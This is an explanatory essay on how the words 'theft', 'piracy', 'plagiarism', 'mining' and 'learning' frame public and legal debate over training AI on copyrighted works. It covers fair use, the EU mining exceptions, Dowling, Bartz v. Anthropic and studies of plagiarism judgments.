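# How words such as "theft", "plagiarism" and "learning" shape opinion and law on AI training

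## The dispute over AI training and the words used for it

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music and other material when a user asks for it. To train them, companies gather a very large body of existing works, copy it, and use the copies to adjust the numbers inside a model until the model can produce material of the same kind. Many of these works are under copyright, and the companies hold no licence for most of those.

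Writers, artists, publishers and record companies have objected, often in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, updated in November 2026, cites a survey that counts more than 150 lawsuits by copyright owners against AI companies in the United States. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, which Harfield (2026) wrote for the Copyright Alliance, a rights-holders' group, counts eight new lawsuits that month.

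The two sides often agree on what happened but dispute what to call it. When the US record industry sued Suno, a company that sells AI-generated music, Suno told the court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet (Stober and Dornis, 2025, *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*). Opponents call such training theft, piracy or plagiarism, while companies tend to say that their models learn. European lawmakers had already written rules for what they called mining. Most of these words imply a judgment, and people choose them partly in the hope that voters, legislators and judges will adopt that judgment.

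### How a company trains a model

One example will serve throughout. A novelist publishes a book, and an AI company wants it in its training data.

The company first needs a copy of the novel. It can license one from the publisher, buy the printed book and scan it, collect the text from a website, or download it from a pirate site. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both bought print books and downloaded pirated ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. With any of these methods, the company ends up with the complete text on its own machines. It usually makes further copies as it cleans the file and merges it into a data set with millions of other documents.

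Training is a long series of guesses and corrections. Software cuts the novel into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the model a stretch of them. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows in the novel, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token more likely. It repeats this across the whole data set. The finished model contains no file of the novel that anyone could open, but the accumulated adjustments let it write new text, one token at a time, that resembles the text it trained on.

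Sometimes the shifts in a model's parameters store training material closely enough for the model to reproduce it nearly word for word, which is called memorisation. Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* by prompting models with 50 tokens from a book and computing the probability that each model would continue with the next 50 exactly as printed. For a passage the model has not memorised, that probability is close to zero. Even a model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would get all 50 right less than once in a quadrillion attempts. A high probability is therefore hard to explain unless the parameters retain something of the passage.

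Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but the seven largest had memorised a few books to what the researchers call an enormous degree. All seven had memorised the same passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and models from Meta, Alibaba and Google shared other memorised passages too. Cooper and colleagues suggest that other sources may have quoted these passages so often that a model could memorise them without being trained on the whole book. A model's ability to recite our novelist's most famous paragraph therefore does not by itself prove that the company copied her novel, and its failure to recite the paragraph does not prove that the company left the novel out.

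### What the law reserves to owners, and what it permits

Copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, which in the United States include the rights to copy it, distribute copies, make adaptations such as translations and films, and perform or display it in public. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes the copyright, unless a legal exception applies. Copyright does not cover ideas or general style, so another writer may borrow a novelist's theme or imitate her manner as long as he does not copy her text.

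The novelist could have two separate complaints. One is about the copies the company made to train its model. The law firm Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that, in the Copyright Office's view, deleting those copies later makes no difference to this complaint. The other is about what the model produces, and for that she would have to show both that the company copied her book and that the output is "substantially similar" to it. A person who says that AI "stole" the novel may mean either complaint or both, and listeners often cannot tell which.

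The main American exception is fair use. Congress wrote four factors into the statute, and courts weigh them together, case by case:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Here the company will argue that building a language model is "transformative", meaning that it puts the novel to a purpose quite different from the novelist's own.
2. The nature of the work. A novel is creative where a timetable is factual, which helps the novelist.
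3. The amount used. The company took the whole book, though a court may accept that if the purpose required it.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value. The Supreme Court has described this factor as the most important. Judges and scholars disagree about whether it covers market dilution, the theory that AI output can harm authors by flooding their market even when it copies no particular work.

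US courts have not settled whether training passes this test. In June 2025 two federal trial judges in California held that training on books was fair use, in suits against Anthropic and Meta, though one of them thought the authors might have won with better evidence of market harm. The Congressional Research Service describes one federal appeals ruling, from September 2026, which went against the copier but concerned a legal search tool that generated no new text. The Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) that some uses of works for training will be fair and some will not. The Department of Justice has since urged a court to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted texts breaks the law.

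That court is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined suits of the Authors Guild, *The New York Times* and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial, and that on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs on it from outsiders. He had not ruled by mid-November. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* describes a hearing in a separate case over song lyrics, where a California judge appeared open to Anthropic's fair use defence. Claims that training is infringement, or that it is fair use, are for now predictions of how judges will rule.

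Some other legal systems have a more specific rule, the text-and-data-mining exception, which lets people copy works so that a computer can search them for patterns. The European Union adopted two of these exceptions in 2019, and Stober and Dornis set out their terms. Article 3 of the EU's copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot forbid this by contract. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access copy works, even for commercial purposes, but they must delete the copies once these are no longer needed for the mining. Owners can opt out of Article 4 by reserving their rights in a machine-readable form, such as a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that web crawlers should leave alone. If the novelist's publisher has done that, the company cannot rely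 on Article 4 to copy her book. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research. Japan's covers uses that do not involve "enjoyment" of the work's expression, and lawyers still debate how far it reaches.

The prevailing view in Europe is that generative training counts as mining, but Stober and Dornis, a computer scientist and a lawyer, disagree. The textbook definitions they cite describe mining as discovering patterns and extracting useful knowledge from a large collection. Finding the key of a song or sorting recordings by instrument would qualify. A company trains a generative model to produce new material that resembles its training data, and nobody can consult the model to find out what the patterns were. Defenders of the prevailing view can reply that a model could not predict a novelist's next word without first extracting patterns from her prose, whatever its owner does with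 it afterwards. The dispute is mainly over whether the definition of mining includes the purpose of the analysis.

### Five words for one act

In plain terms, a company copied a novel into a data set and used it to adjust a model's parameters. The table lists five words people use for this act when they argue about it, and what a listener is likely to infer from each.

| Word | The sentence | Wrongdoer | Victim | Remedy it suggests |
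|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | "The company stole her novel." | The company | The novelist, who has lost something of hers | Punishment |
| Piracy | "The company pirated her novel." | The company | The novelist and her publisher, who have lost sales | Payment |
| Plagiarism | "The company plagiarised her novel." | The company | The novelist, who has lost recognition | Credit |
| Mining | "The company mined her novel." | None | None, unless she had opted out | Nothing, or a fee for access |
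| Learning | "The company's model learned from her novel." | None | None | Nothing |

Each word tends to suggest a remedy, but people who use it may not want that remedy. A novelist who calls AI training "theft" may want a licence fee without wanting anyone punished. She may then have to explain why a thief should only have to pay a fee, whereas someone who asks for a fee but says the model "learned" has to explain why any payment is due.

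The grammar also changes. In the sentences about theft, piracy, plagiarism and mining, the company does something to a book. In the sentence about learning, the model is the subject, the company appears only as its owner, and the copying is not mentioned. That sentence may still be true, but it describes only what happens once the text is already on the company's machines.

A *moral label* is a word that both describes an act and judges it. One way to spot one is to add the opposite judgment and see whether the sentence still sounds natural. "The company copied her novel, and that was fine" is an ordinary opinion, but "The company stole her novel, and that was fine" sounds like a joke or a provocation. "Learning" implies approval, because most people think well of learning, so a speaker who objects to it has to give a reason. "Mining" judges least of the five. Engineers hear it as a neutral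 technical term, though a listener who thinks of land ownership may hear something closer to extraction at another's expense.

A *frame* is broader than a moral label. It is a way of presenting an issue that makes some features prominent and leaves others out, and it doesn't need loaded words. "A company worth billions used a novelist's book and paid her nothing" emphasizes money. "Researchers used millions of books, hers among them, to build a system that helps students write" emphasizes scale and benefit. Both sentences could accurately describe the same training run. A moral label is about the shortest possible frame, since a single verb conveys who acted and whether they did wrong.

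A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, so that people carry conclusions about the second over to the first. "Mining" is plainly a metaphor that treats text as rock. "Learning" invites the inference that because a person may read a novel, remember it and go on to write novels without owing its author anything further, a model may too. Whether that inference holds depends on whether models share the features that make this acceptable in people. Many people who use these words would deny that they are speaking figuratively. Engineers have called the field "machine learning" for decades, and a writer who says "theft" may literally mean that someone took a thing of value without asking. A word can still frame the issue when the speaker regards it as plain description.

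A *framing effect* is a change in people's answers or choices caused by how an issue is presented. Researchers test for one by experiment. Suppose 1,000 people read about the novelist, and a coin toss decides whether each of them gets a version with "stole" or an otherwise identical one with "learned from". All of them then say whether the company should pay her. If 70% of those who read "stole" say yes, compared with 55% of those who read "learned from", the framing effect is 15 percentage points. The coin toss is essential because, outside an experiment, people who already dislike AI companies are more likely to say "theft" and to read others who say it. The word and the opinion would therefore be linked even if the word had no influence.

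### From a word to a law

Before a word can change the law, somebody has to coin it or, more often, apply an old word to a new act, and other people have to repeat it until it becomes common. An audience then has to hear it and think differently as a result, although most audiences will also have heard the opposing word. Somebody has to use it in a hearing or a legal brief. Lawmakers or judges may then adopt the word, act on the judgment behind it, or decide the matter in other terms.

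*How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that at a US Senate hearing in July 2025 the lawyer Maxwell Pritt accused AI companies of "the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history", and the novelist David Baldacci said he felt as though someone had "stolen" all his work. In the Manhattan litigation, OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them. The publishers argue, in Hendrix's summary, that the companies engaged in unlicensed copying to make products that compete with the publishers' own. "Unlicensed copying" is milder than "theft" and fits the statute better, since neither "theft" nor "learning" appears in the four fair use factors.

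"Mining" is the only one of the five words that a legislature has made into a copyright exception, and this happened without any campaign over generative AI. The EU directive of 2019 did not address generative training, but a company's legal position in Europe now depends partly on whether its training counts as mining.

An experiment that randomly assigns people to read different words can measure how a word affects them in the minutes after they read it. For hearings, bills and rulings, the only evidence is the written record of who said what and when, and of what lawmakers or judges then wrote. That record can show that a word came before a bill, but it cannot easily show that the word influenced the bill. A senator who hears "piracy" from a witness and later sponsors a bill on training data may have wanted the bill all along, and may have invited the witness for that reason.

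## "Theft" and "piracy": what the words claim about copying

A listener who accepts that an AI company "stole" a novel will usually also accept that the novel was somebody's property, that the company took it without the owner's consent, that the owner is worse off, and that the company should give it back or face punishment. All four claims are obviously true when a shopper steals a paperback, but each is only partly true when a company copies the text.

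The novelist owns a copyright, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Dowling v. United States* (1985) as a bundle of exclusive rights with precise limits, unlike the ownership of ordinary goods. The owner of a bicycle can refuse every use of it, including harmless ones. A copyright owner can refuse copying, but she can't stop a buyer from reading the book or a critic from quoting it within fair use. So owning the copyright does not settle whether the novelist had the right to refuse the use of her book for training, and if training is fair use, she had no such right.

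AI companies seldom claim to have had the author's consent, arguing instead that they did not need it. The word "took" is more awkward, because the company made one more copy and the author still has every copy she had before.

The novelist can also still sell her book. If she has lost anything, it is money, which could be the price of the copy the company didn't buy, the fee it might have paid for a licence, or later sales to readers who settle for AI-written novels. The copy would have cost a few dollars. The other two losses could be much larger, but they depend on what would have happened otherwise, which is one reason lawyers fight hard over the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the work.

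The novelist still has her novel, so the nearest equivalent to returning it is for the company to delete its copies. Punishment is possible, because American law makes some deliberate commercial infringement a crime, but Congress has relied mainly on civil suits for money.

### Bootleg Elvis records

Federal prosecutors once tried to extend the legal meaning of "stolen" to cover copying, in a case against Paul Dowling, a collector of Elvis Presley recordings who lived near Baltimore. Around 1976, Dowling and a partner in Los Angeles began pressing albums from studio outtakes, film soundtracks and tapes of concerts and television appearances. They paid nothing to the owners of the songs. Dowling mailed several hundred packages a week.

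This was copyright infringement, and Dowling did not appeal his convictions for it. He appealed his convictions on eight counts under the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to move goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines knowing that they are stolen. The government argued that the records were stolen goods because the songs on them were unlicensed, not because he had stolen the vinyl.

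The Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun read the Act as requiring that someone had physically taken the same goods the defendant later shipped. An infringer, he wrote, does not gain physical control of the copyright or "wholly deprive its owner of its use", so infringement "does not easily equate with theft". He also noted that Congress had added criminal penalties for copying slowly, and had made large-scale piracy of records and films a felony only in 1982, with a maximum of five years in prison. Under the government's reading, the Stolen Property Act would have allowed ten years for any infringing goods of enough value that crossed a state line. At oral argument the government conceded that its theory would have let it prosecute *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed about 300 words from former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs.

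*Dowling* is a good answer to the claim that copying is theft under federal law, but a weaker one to someone who uses the word in conversation. The justices were interpreting one criminal statute, under a rule that courts read such statutes narrowly, and Blackmun allowed that people may loosely connect infringement with wrongful taking. In 1985, too, how a copier obtained material was a separate question from what he did with it. Blackmun declined to consider a second argument, that the bootleggers had obtained the source tapes illicitly, because the indictment had not charged them with that.

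Prosecutors had to drop the theory, according to *Interstate Transportation Of Stolen Property*, a page in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for federal attorneys. In the 1990s they tried the wire fraud statute instead, against David LaMacchia. According to the judge's account in the Online Ethics Center's copy of *Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, the indictment alleged a scheme that cost software owners more than a million dollars, but it did not allege that LaMacchia had sought or gained anything from it. The judge dismissed the charge. In 1997 Congress closed the gap with the No Electronic Theft Act, which put "theft" in its title but defined the crime as copyright infringement.

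Techdirt's *Court Says That Copying Code Is Not Really Theft Under The Law* describes a later ruling, in a case involving code from Goldman Sachs, in which the judges seemed to dislike their own result and blamed how Congress had drafted the statutes. A judge can think "theft" is roughly the right moral description of the conduct and still find that the statute doesn't cover it.

### "You wouldn't steal a car"

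While courts were refusing to treat copying as theft, the music and film industries were trying to persuade the public that it was. Their best-known attempt is a short advertisement that the Motion Picture Association of America put at the start of many DVDs. Viewers read in captions that they wouldn't steal a car, a handbag, a mobile phone or a DVD, and then that downloading pirated films was stealing. Someone who steals one of those four objects takes it away from its owner, whereas a studio still has its film after someone downloads a copy, though it may lose a sale.

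Starting in 2003, the record companies also sued thousands of individual file-sharers. Some defendants in copyright cases objected to the vocabulary. In 2013, when Hollywood studios were suing the file-hosting service Hotfile, a federal judge in Florida restricted the studios' use of words such as "piracy", "theft" and "stealing" in front of the jury. Jurors had to decide whether Hotfile was liable for infringement, and a lawyer who kept calling its conduct theft would have been telling them that it was. The parties settled before the trial.

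Stuart Green, a professor of criminal law at Rutgers, argued in a 2012 newspaper article that the campaign had mostly failed. He cited several studies, including his own with the psychologist Matthew Kugler, in which ordinary people drew a sharp moral line between file-sharing and real theft even when the property was worth the same. He also pointed to two bills from that period, the Stop Online Piracy Act and another with "Theft of Intellectual Property" in its full name. Neither became law. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Green said that applying the penalties for property crimes to this conduct was "sort of overkill" and out of step with people's intuitions.

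This is decent evidence that years of advertising did not persuade most people that the two acts were equivalent, but it's a poor measure of how much the advertising changed opinion, because nobody knows how many people would have made the same distinction without it. Changes in downloading habits don't help much either, since they could also have been caused by the industry's lawsuits against its customers or by the cheap legal alternatives that appeared in the same years.

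### Is "theft" a fair word?

In ordinary speech, "theft" can mean withholding money owed as well as taking property. Many people call an employer's refusal to pay for overtime wage theft, and few find the phrase strained. By the same reasoning, a company that uses a novel without paying for it has kept the novelist's fee.

The law has also stretched the concept of theft, as Green himself explains. Lawmakers and judges found ways to punish people who took train rides, gas for streetlights or business goodwill without paying. In 1962 the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law, defined property as "anything of value". Anyone who rejects the word "theft" only because the novelist still has her manuscript would have to explain why the law came to treat taking a train ride without paying as theft.

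The fullest defence of the word "theft" for AI is Goetze's *AI Art is Theft* (2024), a philosophy paper about image generators. An open letter by artists, journalists and academics had called AI image generation the greatest art heist in history. Goetze replies that this is obviously false if taken literally, because no artist lost an original, but argues that developers do take artists' labour. The argument comes from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who held that people own themselves, and therefore their work, and therefore what they make by working on materials that were free to everyone. A painter works on a common stock of ideas, stories and techniques, so she owns her painting. A developer who collects the painting from the web to build a model is like a baker who makes a cake from a farmer's stolen grain, because both do real work on materials they had no right to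 use.

Comparing a developer who trains AI on a painting to a thief who steals a farmer's grain has two problems. The painter still has her painting, unlike the farmer, who has lost grain. Painters also work from other people's paintings all the time, so if the developer is a thief, most artists may be thieves as well.

Goetze answers both by arguing that stealing is wrong because it means using something that belongs to another person without her consent, which can happen even if she keeps it. Artists can study each other's pictures without asking because, by custom, people who share art expect others to learn from it. No such custom covered the mass collection of art for training, so on this view developers had to ask. Goetze compares this to a social network that targets advertising using personal details people posted for their friends. Scale also matters, because a human artist draws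 on a few works at a time and paints slowly, while a generator draws on as many as billions of images and can push the artists who made them out of their own market.

Some artists who call AI training "theft" seem to be complaining mostly about a lack of respect. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, participants called training without consent "stealing" and "theft", but also "scummy" and an "invasion of privacy". One complained that nobody had asked the artists' permission.

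Goetze's best argument is the appeal to custom, but customs change. The argument is strong for a drawing posted in 2015, when hardly any artist expected this use, and weaker for one posted today by somebody who knows how companies build models and has not objected. It also supports "breach of trust" about as well as "theft". As Goetze says, it is an ethical argument rather than a legal one, since the Supreme Court decided in 1991 that labour alone is not enough for copyright protection.

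Wage theft is an imperfect comparison too. A contract and a statute fix what the worker is owed before anyone accuses the employer, but the fair use cases have yet to decide whether the novelist was owed a fee. Green makes this objection about downloading, arguing that saying the downloader stole the money he should have paid assumes that he owed it, and that in most cases nobody can know whether he would have bought the song.

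The essayist Scott Alexander calls the wider pattern the noncentral fallacy. A speaker puts something in a category whose typical member provokes a strong reaction, and the audience reacts the same way even though this member lacks the features that provoked the reaction. Someone who says "taxation is theft" is drawing on the audience's feelings about burglars. On this view, "the company stole her novel" works the same way. People are angry at thieves largely because the victims lose their property, whereas a novelist whose book is copied still has it.

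*Defending the non-central fallacy*, a reply to Alexander, makes the fair point that an argument can fit this pattern and still be sound. It says the critic must show that the argument stops being convincing once it is spelled out. Here the argument is roughly that the company used her work for profit without asking or paying her, and that she should have had a say. Plenty of people would find that persuasive without the word "theft".

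Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether stealing is wrong because of the loss or because of the missing consent. Suppose a joyrider takes a car overnight and returns it washed, with a full tank. The owner has lost almost nothing but has good reason to be angry. English law punishes this as taking a vehicle without consent, not as theft, because theft requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently. Green recommends a similar distinction for copying, using terms such as "unauthorized use" and "misappropriation", partly because he thinks a crime's name affects how severely the law punishes it.

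### Pirated books and trained models

The law has accepted "piracy" more readily than "theft". Congress put the word in the title of the Piracy and Counterfeiting Amendments Act of 1982, and Blackmun defined it in *Dowling*. A bootleg record contains a performance that the record company never released, while a pirated one is an unauthorised copy of a performance already on the market. Used this way, the word describes where a copy came from and doesn't cover what somebody later does with it.

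That distinction decided much of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by the novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic built its library. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup found that Anthropic knew these collections were pirated. He wrote that it had many places to buy books but "preferred to steal them".

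By 2024 the company had become uneasy about training on pirated books, though it kept them. It asked major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and instead bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Alsup ruled that training the models on the books was fair use, partly because he saw training as similar to a person's reading. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use because Anthropic had only replaced a paper copy with a more convenient one. Downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use. PPC Land's *Court finds fair use in AI training but rejects piracy defense* quotes him calling this "its own use — and not a transformative one". Alsup used the verb "steal" for this downloading, in a ruling that Anthropic partly won.

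Alsup left unclear whether a company infringes copyright if it downloads a pirated book, trains on it and deletes it at once. He wrote that such piracy is "inherently, irredeemably infringing" when the company could have bought the book. But ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) also reproduces the next lines, where he said that he need not decide the case on that rule because Anthropic had kept its copies for other purposes. The law firm Goodwin concludes in *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) that he declined to rule on the point. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* reads him as holding that training is fair use however the company obtained the books, and disagrees. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* also criticises the ruling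 on training, but welcomes the one on the library.

The four inferences from "theft" help to explain why the downloading looks so much worse. The books were on sale, the pirate sites had no permission to offer them, and the sellers lost at least the price of a copy, if Anthropic would otherwise have bought one. Training on a purchased copy is different because somebody has been paid, though that may not be the author. A novelist gets no royalty when a company buys her book second-hand, yet people don't call the purchase piracy, so their use of the word depends more on whether the copy was lawful than on whether the author earned anything. Even some firm defenders of training accept the word for the downloading. The blogger GiovanH, who argues that training is analysis and that learning from a work is not theft, says it is obviously illegal for a company to pirate the material first.

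The parties in *Bartz* agreed to settle in August 2025, before a trial over the pirated copies. Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, which Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes as the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the money covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before costs and fees, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. By April 2026, rights holders had claimed payment for 91.3% of the works. Several appeals followed the settlement's approval in July.

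The settlement pays only for books that Anthropic downloaded from Library Genesis or the Pirate Library Mirror and whose owners had registered the copyright in time. These books qualify whether or not a model was trained on them, while a book that Anthropic only bought, scanned and trained on earns nothing. However, the authors released Anthropic from claims over its past copying of the listed works, not only the piracy. They kept their claims over model outputs and over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward. Because the parties settled, no jury decided what the downloading was worth. Alsup had thought the authors' case on it strong but not certain to succeed.

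Press reports tended not to separate the piracy from the training. The full headline of Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the books as "used to train Claude". The headline is accurate, because Anthropic did train on parts of the pirated collections, but a reader could easily conclude that the company was paying for the training, which Alsup had ruled fair use.

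## "Plagiarism": credit and moral judgment

To plagiarise is to present someone else's words or ideas as your own, so naming the author is usually enough to avoid it. Copyright infringement does not depend on credit, so crediting the authors would not have helped Anthropic in court. A company that downloads a pirated novel infringes the copyright even if it credits the novelist. Training on *Middlemarch* infringes no copyright, even if the company never mentions George Eliot, because the copyright expired long ago.

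Plagiarism Today's *A Very Brief History of Plagiarism* (2026) calls plagiarism an ethical issue and not, by itself, a legal one. Schools, journals and employers punish it, mostly without involving a court. *Automated plagiarism* (Martin, 2026) gives cases of plagiarism without copyright infringement. A writer can plagiarise a text that never had a copyright. A supervisor who puts his own name on a subordinate's work may own the copyright in it and still be a plagiarist. Plagiarism also covers ideas, which copyright does not. A playwright who uses "To be, or not to be" without mentioning Shakespeare is not plagiarising, because the audience knows the source.

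Frye (2020) notes in *Plagiarize This Paper* that the English word "plagiarism" comes from the Latin *plagium*, a kidnapping. Frye, a law professor and critic of the concept, argues that academics encourage copying as long as they get the credit, and that they use plagiarism rules to claim a kind of ownership over ideas that copyright law denies them.

People also don't call a practice plagiarism when they accept it. Politicians read speeches that their staff wrote, and celebrities put their names on books by ghostwriters. Martin calls this "institutionalised plagiarism" and gives the example of Donald Trump's *The Art of the Deal*, which Tony Schwartz wrote. Ghostwriting fits the usual definition of plagiarism, but hardly anyone calls it that. The word is therefore a moral label, which people tend to use only once they have decided that taking the credit was wrong.

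### Where "plagiarism machine" came from

Critics were accusing image generators of plagiarism before ChatGPT existed. On September 2, 2022, The New York Times' *AI-Generated Art Won a Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* mentioned opponents who thought such apps were essentially "a high-tech form of plagiarism".

The linguist Noam Chomsky made almost the same phrase famous about five months later, in an interview with the YouTube channel EduKitchen. Dhanrajani's *'High-tech plagiarism'* (2023) had reported on it by February 13, 2023. According to Open Culture's *Noam Chomsky on ChatGPT* (2023), when asked about the future of the academic essay, Chomsky called the use of ChatGPT "basically high-tech plagiarism" and "a way of avoiding learning". He meant that students would hand in work they had not written and that professors would find it harder to catch them. He largely blamed dull teaching, and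 recalled passing a boring chemistry course in 1945 with a friend's notes. His complaint was about students, not about whether OpenAI had infringed anyone's copyright.

In March 2023 Chomsky used the word differently. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, he, Roberts and Watumull accused the chatbot of "plagiarism and apathy and obviation", complaining that it summarised the standard arguments on a question and refused to take a position of its own.

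The earliest use of "plagiarism machine" for AI that can be roughly dated seems to be in Plagiarism Today's *Is Plagiarism a Feature of AI?*, though older ones may well exist. The article is undated, but it mentions Chomsky's February remark and describes contract talks that broke down before Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023. It concludes that AI probably is a plagiarism machine but need not be. The Writers Guild of America East had just declared that "plagiarism is a feature of the AI process".

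Plagiarism Today's concern was missing attribution. Its main example was Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Asked which of two processors was faster, Bard closely followed a report by the website Tom's Hardware and used "we" as if Google had run the tests. The article also suggests that companies might prefer not to name sources because, when an output is very close to a particular work, a credit line is the first piece of evidence that the company used it.

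During the writers' strike, "plagiarism machines" became a slogan. In a Reuters story, the Inquirer's *'Plagiarism machines'*, the guild's chief negotiator, Ellen Stutzman, said some members used the phrase as their name for AI. One was Deric Hughes, a board member of the guild's western branch. In *Why AI Is the Most Important Issue in the Writers' Strike*, Haddon, a fellow guild member, writes that Hughes tried the image generator Midjourney in August 2022 and then asked friends who were concept artists about it. They told him that their smaller jobs were drying up and that they had found such programs were using their work. Haddon explains the phrase as a reference to "wide-scale theft".

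Another board member, John Rogers, meant the term mainly as a criticism of the models' ability. In ABC7's *Striking writers explain why they must address AI 'plagiarism machines' now*, he says that models "don't really write" and that he worries executives will try to replace writers with them anyway.

On May 23, Keegin (2023) turned the phrase against students in *ChatGPT Is a Plagiarism Machine*. Keegin, a doctoral student who taught philosophy at Tulane University, was angry about essays he believed AI had written. In a reply, *What Counts as Cheating?*, the writing professor Krause (2023) called him "unhinged" but admitted that Keegin was not alone.

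Within a few months, "plagiarism" could mean a student cheating, a chatbot leaving out its source, a program producing nothing new, or a company taking artists' work. Only the last is about training, and the people who made that complaint were not mainly asking for credit. The guild wanted to keep AI out of its members' jobs, so crediting screenwriters on a machine-written script would not have ended the strike.

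### Experiments on credit

*The Property in Intellectual Property* (Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier, 2026) offers the best recent evidence on how people judge lost credit. It starts from the premise that a copier can take away someone's credit for a song, though not the song itself. An audience that believes Patrick wrote Luke's song will not admire Luke for it, so Patrick gains credit that Luke loses. The usual objection to calling copying "theft", that the owner still has the original, therefore fails for credit. The audience loses something too, because it is misled about who is talented and who is generous.

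Their first study tested whether people judge plagiarism more harshly when it misattributes more credit. Each of 657 Americans read about two acts of plagiarism that differed, as far as possible, in only one respect, and had to choose which was morally worse. If that difference didn't matter, the answers should have split about evenly.

In one case of a pair, John writes a piano piece for his friend Billy's graduation, and Kevin sends it to Billy as his own. In the other, the plagiarized work is a guitar piece that Luke wrote for no one in particular. Of those who compared such cases, 62% thought the plagiarist who deprived the composer of more gratitude was worse. When the cases differed in how much gratitude the plagiarist received, 60% thought the one who received more was worse. When they differed in how impressive the work was, 63% thought the one who passed off the more impressive work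 was worse. The largest majority, 72%, thought it worse to deceive a larger audience.

These effects are real but fairly modest. In three of the four comparisons, close to four people in ten chose the other man. Darcy and colleagues point out that a forced choice can exaggerate a difference, because people who saw almost no difference still had to choose. The result for audience size is also weaker because, in the example they print, the man judged worse sends the piece separately to six friends and so tells six lies, while the other man tells one.

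The second study looked beyond ordinary plagiarism. Each of 1,355 Americans read one short story and rated the main character's behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 6 (completely acceptable). Ratings from 1 to 3 counted as "unacceptable". The study's description of the law simplifies the rules in common-law countries such as the United States.

| What the character did | Legal? | Called it unacceptable | Average rating |
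|---|---|---|---|
| Published a colleague's unwritten plot as his own | Yes | 94% | 1.36 |
| Published a colleague's written story as his own | No | 95% | 1.31 |
| Put his name on a forgotten novel by a dead author | Yes | 93% | 1.54 |
| Submitted an AI-written story as his own | Unclear | 86% | 2.04 |
| Took the credit for a ghostwriter's book | Yes | 85% | 2.00 |
| Published a hateful novel under a pen name | Yes | 82% | 2.07 |
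| Published an uplifting book under a pen name | Yes | 7% | 5.33 |
| Posted fan fiction or a similar adaptation, with credit | No | 4% | 5.55 |

Legality made almost no difference to these judgments. People condemned taking a plot about as strongly as taking the finished text, though both ratings were near the top of the scale, so the study was unlikely to detect a small difference. They also condemned plagiarizing a forgotten author who wrote more than a century ago, which shows that people will condemn plagiarism even when nobody loses money.

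The ghostwriting result is more surprising, because the ghostwriter had agreed to the job. An essay in Fortune (2026) treats ghostwriting as an ethical grey area, roughly as publishers do. But the experiment used an unflattering example, in which a wealthy businessman with no writing experience wanted to be seen as an author, so he hired an unknown writer whom he never mentioned. Participants might have judged a retired athlete less harshly if he had thanked "my friend and collaborator" in the acknowledgments.

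In the AI story, Michael is testing a writing system when it produces a captivating short story. He hides where it came from, sends it unchanged to a literary magazine under his own name, and enjoys the praise. Participants judged him almost exactly as they judged the businessman. Michael doesn't take credit from any human author, so they were presumably reacting to his deception of readers. The result supports Chomsky's original complaint about students quite well, but it has no direct bearing on AI training, because participants weren't told whose work the system trained on.

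Two of the other comparisons are hard to interpret. Darcy and colleagues argue that people condemned the first pen name because it shielded the author from blame he deserved. But that novel was violently racist and justified terrorism, so readers may just have hated it. The fan fiction writer gave full credit and earned nothing, so his 4% doesn't show whether people would forgive a company that credited its sources and made billions from them. The researchers say they don't know how people would weigh money against credit, and suggest testing a band that earns a lot from cover versions.

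### Copyright as a rule against plagiarism

Many people seem to think that copyright is mainly about credit. Legal scholars have long argued over whether intellectual property law should aim to encourage people to create or to recognise a natural right in what they have made. *Intellectual Property Law's Plagiarism Fallacy* (Mandel, Fast and Olson, 2015) found that the most common view among the public was instead that the law exists to prevent plagiarism.

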